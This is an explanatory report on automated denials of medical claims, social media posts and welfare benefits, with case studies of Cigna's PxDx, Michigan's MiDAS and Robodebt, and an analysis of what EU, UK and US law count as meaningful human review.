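# Automated denial of claims and content without meaningful human review

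## What an automated denial is and where a person can enter

Health insurers refuse to pay for tests, social media platforms take down posts, and public benefit agencies stop payments or demand money back. These decisions affect large numbers of people. Software now does much of this work, often with a person still formally in charge. For example, a doctor signs the insurer's letter, or an examiner's name appears in the agency's file.

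An automated denial is a rejection, removal or stoppage that a system's output decides, whether or not a person formally signs it. Rejections that a doctor signs in a batch without opening the files are automated denials. If an examiner uses software to find a suspicious file and then works out the case from the payslips, the decision is the examiner's own. Many systems produce a proposed denial, which takes effect only after a person confirms it. Much of the dispute about these systems is over whether the person confirming the denials corrects the wrong ones.

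### A medical claim

US health insurers check at several points whether a plan covers a patient's care. Prior authorization is the insurer's approval, which a patient needs before treatment for the plan to pay. Concurrent review takes place during treatment, and claims review usually takes place after the doctor or hospital has sent the bill. A patient who is denied coverage can make an internal appeal, in which the insurer reviews its own decision. People with private coverage can then ask for external review by a body independent of the plan. These distinctions come from *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an overview by KFF, a US health policy research organisation.

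Medicare is the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65. The government runs traditional Medicare, and private insurers run the Medicare Advantage plans that enrollees can choose instead. Federal rules forbid Medicare Advantage plans from deciding medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and they require a health care professional to review any denial based on medical necessity. KFF notes that the government is testing AI for prior authorization of specific services in traditional Medicare in six states, in a pilot called WISeR.

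Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland whose employer's plan Cigna managed, went through claims review and both kinds of appeal over a $350 blood test. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reconstructed his case with The Capitol Forum. His doctor ordered the test in the autumn of 2021 because of a suspected vitamin D deficiency, which the test confirmed. Cigna's software for such claims, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), uses the billing codes to check whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test necessary. If it is, the claim is paid automatically. If not, the software produces a proposed denial, which goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that they signed these denials in batches without seeing patient records. Cigna replied that it was "incorrect" to describe its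 doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, and declined to give details.

The letter denying Van Terheyden's claim had a medical director's signature and said the test was not "medically necessary". The physician also gets a letter, which according to The Cigna Group explains that the office can appeal or resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code. Van Terheyden appealed. In April 2022 a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previously documented deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. In late June a doctor at an outside firm reviewed the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

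In its defence, Cigna Healthcare (2023) says that PxDx applies only after treatment and to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that PxDx denials amount to less than 1% of the company's claims. These restrictions limit the harm a wrong denial can do, but they don't show whether the doctor's signature added anything to the automated decision.

### A social media post

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removes millions of posts and accounts a day, most of them automatically, according to its *How technology detects violations*. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two steps. First, a model makes a prediction from the text or image, for example that the post is hate speech. A separate program then uses that prediction to choose whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the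 company's systems may remove a post when the prediction of a violation is near-certain, and otherwise rank it for review by how fast it is spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely a violation is.

Meta's software can act without that assessment on posts that closely match ones Meta has already judged to break its rules. In an example Meta gives of how this can go wrong, one image shows a misleading headline about public health, a second is a screenshot of the first, and a third looks almost the same but has two words changed, which makes the headline accurate. Matching software may miss this difference, which a person would easily see, and Meta concedes that overly aggressive settings would remove millions of harmless posts.

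Suppose the software does take down the third image. Its owner can appeal, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, last updated in March 2026. Meta promises that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but the document contains no such promise for a single post. Meta is also moving in stages towards what it calls "AI-first enforcement". It reports that in early tests on sexual solicitation, its newer systems caught more than twice as much violating content as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If Meta's own figures hold up, a human check could make decisions worse in some areas, so a person's involvement does not by itself show that decisions are better.

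### A benefit payment

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to find and punish benefit fraud. How it worked is on record because claimants sued the contractors and officials behind it. The fullest account is in the *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

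MiDAS received applications and fortnightly reports from claimants, and wage and dismissal information from employers. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, drew benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer then told the agency that she had quit voluntarily, which would have made her ineligible. In May 2014 an examiner looked at her file and opened a fraud case.

1. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to Cahoo's online account and sent her an email asking her to check the account. Emails of this type did not mention fraud.
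2. The questionnaire asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers to the second question. Anyone who ticked "I needed the money" received a finding of intentional fraud, even after denying any intent.
3. Cahoo did not reply. Claimants with paperless accounts had ten days, after which the program's rules treated silence as proof of intentional fraud.
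4. In May 2015 MiDAS issued two notices. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid her. The other accused her of misleading it on purpose, without giving grounds. The agency wanted $7,095 back and added a penalty of four times that sum, $28,380.
5. She had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes with agencies. After that the agency could take tax refunds and part of a claimant's wages.

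Cahoo says she never saw the questionnaire. Her testimony was less clear on whether she knew of the later notices, and the agency's records show 22 visits to her online account between the questionnaire and the finding of fraud. The agency overturned the finding in February 2017, when it re-examined old cases under a settlement.

### Four kinds of system

PxDx and the part of MiDAS that found Cahoo guilty both applied fixed rules that people had written in advance, so neither was AI in the current sense. PxDx used a list of permitted pairs of codes. The part of MiDAS used a set of "logic trees", in which each answer (or missing answer) led down a branch to a result. Cigna Healthcare insists that PxDx is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It is fair to say that PxDx is not artificial intelligence, but denying that it is an algorithm depends on an unusually narrow use of the word.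 KFF quotes a definition under which any set of rules applied to a dataset is an algorithm.

Data matching compares two records that ought to agree and treats a discrepancy as a sign of error or fraud. The best-known example is Robodebt, the popular name for an Australian scheme that claimed back welfare payments. It went through several versions between 2015 and 2019, and Services Australia records that an early one was manual. The agency compared the income that people had declared with the income on file at the tax office. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues on the staff of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, explains that a compliance officer used to take part in every investigation. The officer asked for payslips, generally wrote to the employer if none came, and could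 use averaged annual income only as a last resort. The online version of July 2016 left people to find and enter their old pay data themselves. If none arrived in time, the system went straight to the average.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. Her annual income of $26,000 averages to $1,000 a fortnight, so the system treats her as having earned that much even in the fortnights when she truthfully declared nothing, and it calculates a debt. Australian law set entitlements by the fortnight, so the annual figure could not show whether she owed anything. But averaging allowed the agency to go from about 20,000 investigations a year to about 20,000 letters a week.

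Robodebt's treatment of people who did not reply, like Michigan's, was denial by default, a design that rejects a case unless something happens to prevent it, such as a data match, a reply or a successful appeal. Robodebt did this on a national scale with very simple software. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme described the automation as "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its defined actions (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

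In statistical prediction, a model derives the rule from past cases instead of following one that a person wrote, and it outputs a score or a probability, as Meta's does for hate speech. Some health insurers use such models to estimate when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) summarizes a *Health Affairs* article on insurers' use of AI by Michelle Mello and colleagues at Stanford University, and lists the weaknesses they found. The discharge tools rarely have data on whether anyone is at home to help the patient. A model trained on an insurer's past decisions will repeat the bad ones. It is also hard to find out why such a model produced a particular result, which makes the result harder to challenge than a denial based on Cigna's list, where a patient who obtained the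 list could see which code was missing.

Language models, the newest of the four, read documents and write text. They can pull facts out of a medical record, check a request against a coverage rule, or draft a patient's appeal. Mello and her colleagues propose that insurers first use AI to approve clear cases automatically. There are many such cases, since Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023. It is harder to tell how much insurers use language models for denials. In a 2024 survey of 93 insurers by state regulators, 84% reported using AI or machine learning, but that figure includes many uses other than denials, such as disease management programmes.

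### Where a person can enter

A person may decide the case, using the system's output as advice. Australia's compliance officers worked this way before 2016. A data match opened the file, and an officer gathered the evidence. Meta's reviewers also decide cases when the software is unsure whether a post is bullying. Meta's *How review teams work* describes how the company routes such posts to people who know the language and the subject. The main risk here is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it.

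Signing off on a proposed denial, as Cigna's medical directors did, is a smaller role, because the system has already produced a result and the reviewer can change it only by refusing to confirm it. The override rate is the share of the system's proposals that reviewers change before they take effect. A low override rate can mean that the reviewers are careless or that the system is very accurate. The detection rate, the share of wrong proposed denials that reviewers catch, measures review quality more directly, but calculating it requires knowing which proposals were wrong.

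The remaining opportunity for human review comes after the denial, on appeal. The appeal rate is the share of denials that the affected person or a representative challenges, and the overturn rate is the share of appealed denials that the appeal body reverses. Both rates affect how many wrong denials are corrected. If only one in twenty wrongly denied people appeals, even a flawless appeal body leaves nineteen of every twenty wrong denials in place.

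Michigan had people in all three positions. Staff could open a fraud case, enter a claimant's answers and make the finding of fraud themselves, and administrative law judges heard appeals. But staff who made a finding worked from the same logic trees as the program's nightly run. The agency later estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings from the period potentially came from full automation, but the court saw no apparent dispute that all 67,740 people on the state's list had gone through those trees in some way.

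Michelle Davison was one of them. Employees are named at every stage of her case but one, and an examiner swore that he had decided it himself and that his manager had approved. Davison had not answered a questionnaire sent to an address where she probably no longer lived. The decision trees classified a failure to answer as intentional fraud, no matter who applied them. She says she learned of the finding only when the agency intercepted her tax refund, long after the appeal deadline. The agency eventually accepted a late appeal, and she won it in May 2017.

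Legal standards vary, but the underlying distinction is between meaningful and nominal review. In a meaningful review, a person with the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result considers the case itself. A nominal review exists on paper but does not change outcomes when the system is wrong. Mello and her colleagues worry mostly that reviewers at insurance companies may lack time, expertise and incentives. Van Terheyden's internal appeal suggests another problem. Judging by the letter he received, the second Cigna doctor did consult his records but reached the same answer as the software, because the doctor looked for an earlier diagnosis. The outside reviewer asked whether this patient had needed the test.

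## Why systems end up rejecting by default

Systems that reject people when information is missing usually do so because of small design choices, such as what the software does with an empty field or which past decisions it learns from. Few designers intend this result. It persists because a wrong rejection often harms the organisation much less than a wrong approval.

### Missing information and missing replies

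Insurers have no direct access to medical records, as Stanford Health Policy notes, so their software works only from what the doctor's office sends. Non-clinical staff often prepare the summaries that insurers rely on. A rule that requires a particular item can check only whether the item arrived. If it didn't, the result is the same whether the patient doesn't qualify or the doctor's office left a field blank.

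*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026), a paper on medical AI, gives an example in which a request omits the dangerous diagnoses. Suppose an insurer covers an imaging test when the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is at least 2%. This patient's risk across all possible diagnoses is 5.57%, so the insurer should approve the test. But the request carries codes only for the most likely explanations, a stomach or esophagus problem and muscle pain, which together have a probability of 70%. The insurer's system never receives the remaining diagnoses, which include the dangerous ones, and it denies the test. Sending the full list would not help if the insurer approved imaging only when a serious diagnosis was more likely than not, because a danger can be well worth testing for at a probability far below 50%.

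A missing reply to a letter is also missing information, but in Michigan and under Robodebt it counted against the claimant. This assumes that an innocent person would have replied, but many innocent people may never see the letter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspected claimants committed fraud, and 80 of those 100 stay silent. Suppose 40% of the 900 innocent people also stay silent, because the letter went to an old address or an online account they rarely open. Then 360 of the 440 silent people are innocent. Silence raises the probability of fraud only from 10% to 18%, even though a guilty person in this example is twice as likely to stay silent as an innocent one.

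### Averages that become limits

Some insurers use discharge tools that base their predictions on how long similar patients needed rehabilitation. For an October 2024 report, the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined internal documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The report describes a patient for whom one such tool, nH Predict, projected 16.6 days of care in 2019. The patient's attorney said the coverage denial came on day 17.

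Ten similar patients might need 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 21, 24 and 28 days of care in a facility. Their average of 16.6 days is reasonable for planning how many beds the facility needs. But if coverage stops at the average, four of the ten lose care they need, and the other six patients' unused days don't help them. A prediction can be accurate for the group and still be a bad rule for ending an individual's care.

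### Automatic approval and the cases left over

Automatic approval prevents default rejection for most patients, but it also changes the mix of requests that reviewers see. Suppose 70 of every 1,000 requests deserve a denial and software automatically approves 800 of the others. Reviewers then get the remaining 200, of which 35% deserve a denial, compared with 7% if they saw every request. They may come to expect a reason to refuse, and they see fewer ordinary requests to compare with a doubtful one.

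In 2021, UnitedHealthcare considered a model of this kind that sorted requests into "auto approved" and "force pended", meaning held for staff. Its factors included the service's current denial rate, the potential for fraud or waste, and the labour an automatic approval would save. Using the current denial rate creates a feedback loop, because a service that reviewers have often denied is more likely to go back to them. According to committee minutes that the Subcommittee on Investigations obtained, early testing produced faster reviews and more denials. The minutes attributed the extra denials to evidence against the treatment that the original reviews had missed. Clinicians still made the denials. Some of the extra ones may have been right, but the only evidence for that is the company's own explanation.

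### Learning from past denials

The way an insurer measures a model's errors can perpetuate the insurer's past mistakes. CVS used requests submitted in 2017 and most of 2018 to build a model that predicted which hospital and nursing facility admissions it would approve. The company counted a "mistake" whenever the model approved a request that CVS staff thought they should have denied. It did not count wrongful denials. A 2022 audit by the federal health department's inspector general, cited by the Subcommittee on Investigations, found that 13% of the Medicare Advantage denials in its sample should have been approvals. A model that repeated such wrongful denials would look more accurate on CVS's measure than one that corrected them.

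Appeals remove few wrongful denials from the data, because a wrongful denial that nobody challenges looks the same as a correct one. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief based on their *Health Affairs* article, describes a further problem with tools that predict whether an appeal will succeed. If an insurer has usually upheld its denials, the tool predicts that future appeals will fail, which gives the insurer a reason to keep denying.

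Past denials can be quite predictable. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* tested a model on a year of claims to one payer, which denied 46,101 of 139,615 billing lines. The 20% of lines that the model rated most likely to be denied contained 23,189 of the denials, about half. The model is meant to help billing staff correct claims before submitting them, and it cannot determine whether a denial was correct. Some of the predicted denials were for purely administrative reasons, such as late filing.

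### When removing a post is the cheaper mistake

A platform has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let c be the cost of removing an innocent post, m the cost of leaving a violating post up, and p the probability that the post breaks the rules. Removal has an expected cost of (1 − p)c and leaving the post up has an expected cost of pm. Removal is therefore cheaper when

p > c / (c + m).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong removal (c = 1, m = 9), the threshold is 0.10. About nine in ten posts just above the threshold are innocent, but removing them still does less expected harm than leaving them up. The innocent share of all removed posts is lower, since many will score well above the threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) treats the general problem of making decisions when different errors carry different penalties.

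The threshold depends on whose harm counts. The person who wrote the post bears much of the harm of a wrong removal, while the platform faces complaints from advertisers and governments when it leaves up a post it should have removed. If the platform bears only a tenth of the harm of a wrong removal, c falls to 0.1 and the threshold to about 1%.

Human review gives the platform a third option. Suppose a review costs 0.3 on the same scale and the reviewer is always right. The platform then minimizes its expected losses by leaving up posts with a probability of violation below about 0.03, automatically removing those above 0.70, and reviewing the rest. Facebook similarly says it removes posts automatically only when a violation is nearly certain. As reviews become more expensive, fewer posts are worth reviewing. At a cost of 0.9, none are, and the threshold for automatic removal drops back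 to 0.10. A platform that finds reviewers too expensive may therefore remove many more innocent posts, even if it cares about wrong removals as much as before.

### What a denial costs the payer

An insurer that denies a request still has to pay if the patient appeals and wins. Let V be the cost of the care, which the insurer pays if it approves. If it denies, a share a of patients appeal, a share u of those appeals succeed, and each appeal costs k to handle. The expected cost of denying is

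a(uV + k).

Suppose a treatment costs $10,000, 18% of patients appeal a denial, 95% of those appeals succeed, and each appeal costs the insurer $500 to handle. Denying the treatment then costs the insurer an average of 0.18 × ($9,500 + $500) = $1,800, which is $8,200 less than approving it. The saving disappears only if everyone appeals. The high overturn rate suggests that most of these denials were wrong, but it barely affects the insurer's costs because so few patients appeal.

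CVS estimated that it saved far more by denying care than it could save by approving requests faster. In an October 2022 presentation, the company put its savings from 225,000 denials of inpatient admissions at $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. Automating up to 174,000 approvals would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. Many of the denials may have been justified, so the $2.5 billion does not measure wrongful denial. But the size of those savings helps explain why CVS gave low priority to a plan to require fewer prior authorizations. The lost savings were described as "too large to move forward" in a March 2022 agenda, which the Subcommittee on Investigations obtained along with the presentation.

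A regulator can change the calculation by fining insurers for wrong denials. If a wrong denial leads to a fine F with probability q, the insurer's expected cost rises by qF. In the example, qF must reach $8,200 before denying costs as much as approving. If audits catch one wrong denial in a hundred, the fine has to be $820,000. If every denial overturned on appeal brings a fine, about $48,000 is enough, since 17.1% of denials are overturned. A higher appeal rate also raises the expected cost of denying, but even if half of patients appealed, that cost would be only $5,000.

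The model omits several things that matter to real insurers. A reputation for refusing care can drive away customers. A patient who goes without treatment may need more expensive care later. A denial also saves less if the patient gets a cheaper service instead. In 2022 an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits.

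Medicare's quality ratings, which influence which plan people choose, give insurers a reason to avoid denials that could be overturned. A Humana training presentation warned staff that the company's rating suffered when the outside appeal body overturned its denials. That pressure may weaken. LA Times Studios' *How Clinical Intelligence Eliminates Health Plan Friction* (2026), an interview with a company that sells such software, reports that under the rules for 2027 the ratings will give more weight to health outcomes and patient experience than to administrative process. Medicare's WISeR pilot also links vendors' pay to performance measures that include successful appeals.

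If an insurer can predict who will appeal, penalties of this kind can give it a reason to approve those patients and deny the rest. For example, if each overturned denial cost another $20,000 through lower ratings, denying would be cheaper than approving only for patients whose chance of appealing was below about 34%. In emails from December 2022 and January 2023, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to flag likely appeals. Their stated aim was to make "the correct decision early in the process", but the Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that this concern extended mainly to patients likely to appeal. The emails don't show that the company built such a tool.

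The incentive is different in employer-funded plans, where the employer pays the medical bills and hires an insurer only to run the plan. The insurer does not keep the money saved by a denial, although it may want to show the employer low costs. Employers can also ask for fewer obstacles. *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and other employers have agreed to reform prior authorization in their plans, which cover millions of people.

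### What automation can improve

Human reviewers often disagree about the same file. At a Humana training session in June 2020, seven reviewers considered one request for admission to a long-term hospital. Four voted to deny it and three voted to approve it. Software with fixed rules would decide identical files the same way, though its decision might be wrong every time.

Automation also lets insurers check far more bills than staff could read. Insurers blame hospital coding and billing practices for rising costs, according to The Daily Record's *Insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle over charges* (2026). Humana expects its AI investments to save more than $100 million over a few years. Hospitals use AI too. HCA Healthcare, a large hospital chain, expects it to save about $400 million in 2026. An insurer that gave up automated checks would still face increasingly automated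 billing, and some of what those checks catch will be fraud or error.

The strongest evidence for faster approvals comes from the companies themselves. PYMNTS's *UnitedHealth Spends $1.5 Billion on AI and Wants Double Back* reports that UnitedHealth processes about half of its authorizations in real time and more than 90% within one business day. The company also says that its prescription tool reduced denials linked to missing information by 68%. If so, software can prevent some rejections caused by incomplete requests.

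The industry's promises for 2027 are less clear. The head of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association spoke of answering 80% of electronic *requests* in real time, according to TechTarget's *Major payers say they cut prior authorizations by 11%*. But in its slides for the state insurance regulators' association, NAIC (2026), the industry promises real-time answers for 80% of *approvals*. An insurer could keep the second promise even if every patient it denied waited days for an answer. *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) reports that some insurers have not signed the latest version of the pledge. Insurers must now publish their denial and overturn rates, but a KFF analysis cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *Insurers have cut prior auth requirements by 11%* found these figures of little use because they combine all services and give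 no reasons for denials.

Mello and colleagues say AI could benefit patients by automatically approving clear cases, helping doctors' offices submit complete requests, and finding the relevant records and drafting the letters for appeals. If appeals were easier, more patients would appeal, and wrong denials would cost insurers more. In the survey of insurers they cite, 37% reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. The researchers say there is little concrete evidence of how well these tools work.

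The researchers doubt human reviewers for reasons beyond a lack of time and expertise. When AI selects the evidence and writes the summary, the reviewer may start with a fixed idea of the right answer. Claims staff may also not recognise an invented detail. If they accept wrong outputs, a tool that learns from their choices can get worse. One large insurer had adopted 1,000 AI tools, more than the researchers think anyone could meaningfully oversee. They want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses complex ones without an AI summary or a recommendation to deny. The researchers accept that this would save less time. They evaluated tools for hospitals and doctors at Stanford's health system, so they know insurers' tools less directly.

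### Whether AI "only routes" cases

Insurers often respond to criticism by saying that AI does not issue the denial. UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, said in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied, and Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. In the NAIC slides, the industry commits to having a qualified clinician review every denial "based on medical necessity for clinical factors". That wording does not cover denials for late filing or missing documents.

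Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners told TechTarget that the insurers' claim is technically true, but objected that the technology "determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Ensemble handles billing for hospitals and other providers, which benefit when insurers approve more claims, so her argument needs support from other sources. UnitedHealthcare's minutes provide some, since they describe software that decided which requests to hold for staff. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, an article on the WISeR pilot, warns that such software can become the "default gatekeeper" even when a clinician makes the final decision. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) also write, in a letter to UnitedHealthcare, that insurers' employees "may have been pressured" to follow the machine's recommendations.

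Still, routing can reduce wrong denials. In the earlier example, 930 of 1,000 requests deserve approval. If reviewers wrongly deny one in ten of the good requests they see, they would wrongly deny 93 when reviewing everything. If software first approved 800 good requests, reviewers would see only the other 130 and wrongly deny 13. They might be readier to refuse a file if they knew the software had held it back, but they would have to deny more than 70% of those 130 to cancel the benefit.

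Insurers can also lose that benefit by using the time saved to review more services. In January 2019, CVS projected 16% more requests in the division that handled its Medicare Advantage plans, with 9% fewer clinical staff to review them. The benefit also goes mostly to patients with simple cases. A late 2019 CVS presentation obtained by the Subcommittee on Investigations suggested automatic approval for 12.2% of Medicare Advantage admissions overall but only 2.0% of admissions for care after a hospital stay. CVS did not use the models to decide admissions at the time.

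Sutter wants insurers to publish approval and denial rates separately for the cases that software sends to reviewers and those it does not. The comparison would be hard to interpret because the cases sent to reviewers are probably more doubtful. A better test would be to hide the software's flag and summary from a random half of the reviewers and give both halves similar files. If the software only routes cases, both groups should deny about the same share. Insurers have the files and staff to run this test. Mello told Stanford Health Policy that insurers have so far not shared the information that would support their claims that AI benefits their clients.

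## What law and regulators count as meaningful review

Suppose a licensed doctor at a health insurer opens a list of fifty denials proposed by software. Each entry shows a patient number, a treatment and the reason for refusing it, with a link to the patient's record. The doctor can reject any of the proposed denials, but she approves all fifty at once without opening a single record. This takes her a minute, or 1.2 seconds per patient, which is the average that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors.

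Many laws require a human reviewer to take part in automated denials, but they differ in what they require of the reviewer. Some require the authority to change the result, or expertise in the type of case. Others require the reviewer to look at particular information, or the insurer to prove that the reviewer did. None of the laws discussed here sets a minimum time per case.

### Token review under European law

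Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

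Even under one of these exceptions, an insurer may base an automated decision on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision before it is made. Otherwise, the insurer must rely on one of the article's exceptions, and the patient can usually ask for a person to review the decision afterwards.

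European data protection regulators treat a decision as "solely" automated if someone routinely applies a system's outputs without any actual influence on the result, so adding a signature is not enough to escape the article. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) restates their guidelines in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. These include anything further that the affected person supplies, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. Under the guidelines, the organisation should also record in its data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

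The doctor has authority and probably competence, but she considered only the software's reason. Under these guidelines, her fifty denials are solely automated. The phrase "actual influence" is harder to apply to a conscientious reviewer. A doctor who reads fifty files and finds every denial correct has changed nothing, although she would have stopped a wrong one. The sensible reading is that she must be able and likely to change a wrong result, and a single batch cannot show whether she is.

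Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that its employees had made the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. In a parallel case the court also found automated decision-making at Ola, another ride-hailing company.

### When the score is the decision

A reviewer may also come in only after the important decision has been made elsewhere. The EU Court of Justice addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German company that calculated the credit score at issue. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors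 and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual lending decisions.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges reasoned that if calculating the score did not count as a decision, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one, and the bank generally did not know how the score worked.

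The judges looked at how much the score affected the outcome, not at what the bank's employees read or how long they took. If the doctor's insurer buys its proposed denials from an outside vendor and confirms almost all of them, the vendor may be making decisions under Article 22, however carefully the doctor reads. But such frequent agreement, like a low override rate, could mean that the system is accurate, and the judges gave no method for telling whether it does.

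The ruling applies less clearly to an insurer that runs its own software. That insurer makes the final decision and holds the information needed to explain it, so the gap that worried the judges is smaller. The regulators' ban on token review would still apply to that insurer.

The CJEU also restated that an organisation must be able to show that it follows the GDPR's data protection principles. An insurer that says a human was involved in a decision should therefore expect to produce evidence of it, as Uber had to.

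### Whether Article 22 will change

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the change. The Council's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the next draft also kept the prohibition.

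The April draft would still loosen one exception by letting a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the same decision. If a patient had consented to the use of her health data, an insurer could then more easily deny her claim automatically and provide a human reviewer only if she asked.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes changes to scientific research, pseudonymised data and breach reporting, but none to automated decisions. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.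 The current Article 22 stays in force until the two sides reach a deal.

### British and Californian definitions

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits solely automated decisions more widely, provided that people can find out about them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use health data and other sensitive information. A decision is solely automated if it is made without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision results from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. The Act does not list what a reviewer must read, though ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. The doctor's involvement would probably not be meaningful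 in any ordinary sense of the word, but the Act leaves more room for argument than the European guidelines do.

California's privacy regulator gives a more specific definition in its rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from January 2027. A human decision-maker must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody does this, the business has extra duties, such as telling people about the technology. The doctor's review doesn't meet this definition because she analysed nothing. The rules may not apply to her employer, however, since California's privacy law exempts much of the medical information that health insurers hold under other laws.

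### Who may deny care in the United States

US health insurance rules mostly specify who may deny care. Since 2024, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise has had to review a Medicare Advantage plan's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary before the plan issues it. The plan must base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances, including the medical history, the treating physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued guidance that allows plans to use software to predict how long a patient will need rehabilitation. A plan may not end the care based on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition.

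In *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, the insurance law scholar Daniel Schwarcz (2026) regards the federal rule as the most instructive failure to define meaningful review. CMS did not specify what the professional's review must consist of or how anyone would check it. Schwarcz thinks a physician who spends 1.2 seconds on a denial might technically comply. This is plausible for the requirement that a professional review the denial, but the requirement to use the patient's own records is harder to satisfy. If the doctor's software compared only billing codes, the fifty decisions did not rest on clinical notes, and her signing them does not meet that requirement. If the software had extracted facts from the notes, the plan could argue that it had considered each patient even though the doctor had not.

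Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, has a looser rule. Its managed care regulations require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny services, according to KFF, and they don't mention AI. The doctor could probably satisfy them just by working in the right field. The WISeR pilot also requires a clinician to review each denial.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must decide by reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The doctor clearly breaks this rule. The law specifies in general terms what a reviewer must examine, although Schwarcz writes that no state physician-review statute does so. He is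 right that the law sets no minimum time for the review.

Other states have chosen different combinations of requirements:

- Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to deny care on grounds of medical necessity, and does not let an automated process be the sole decision-maker.
- Alabama requires insurers that use AI for prior authorization to base decisions on the patient's clinical history and circumstances.
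- Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to the public, the state insurance department, health care providers in their networks and enrollees.
- Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit and inspect an automated decision system at any time.
- Washington's law, signed in March 2026, lets AI approve prior authorizations but requires a health professional's review before a denial.

KFF notes that nearly all of these laws concern decisions about medical necessity. They may not cover denials made because a plan excludes the treatment. An insurer could comply with a physician-review law and still issue such denials automatically.

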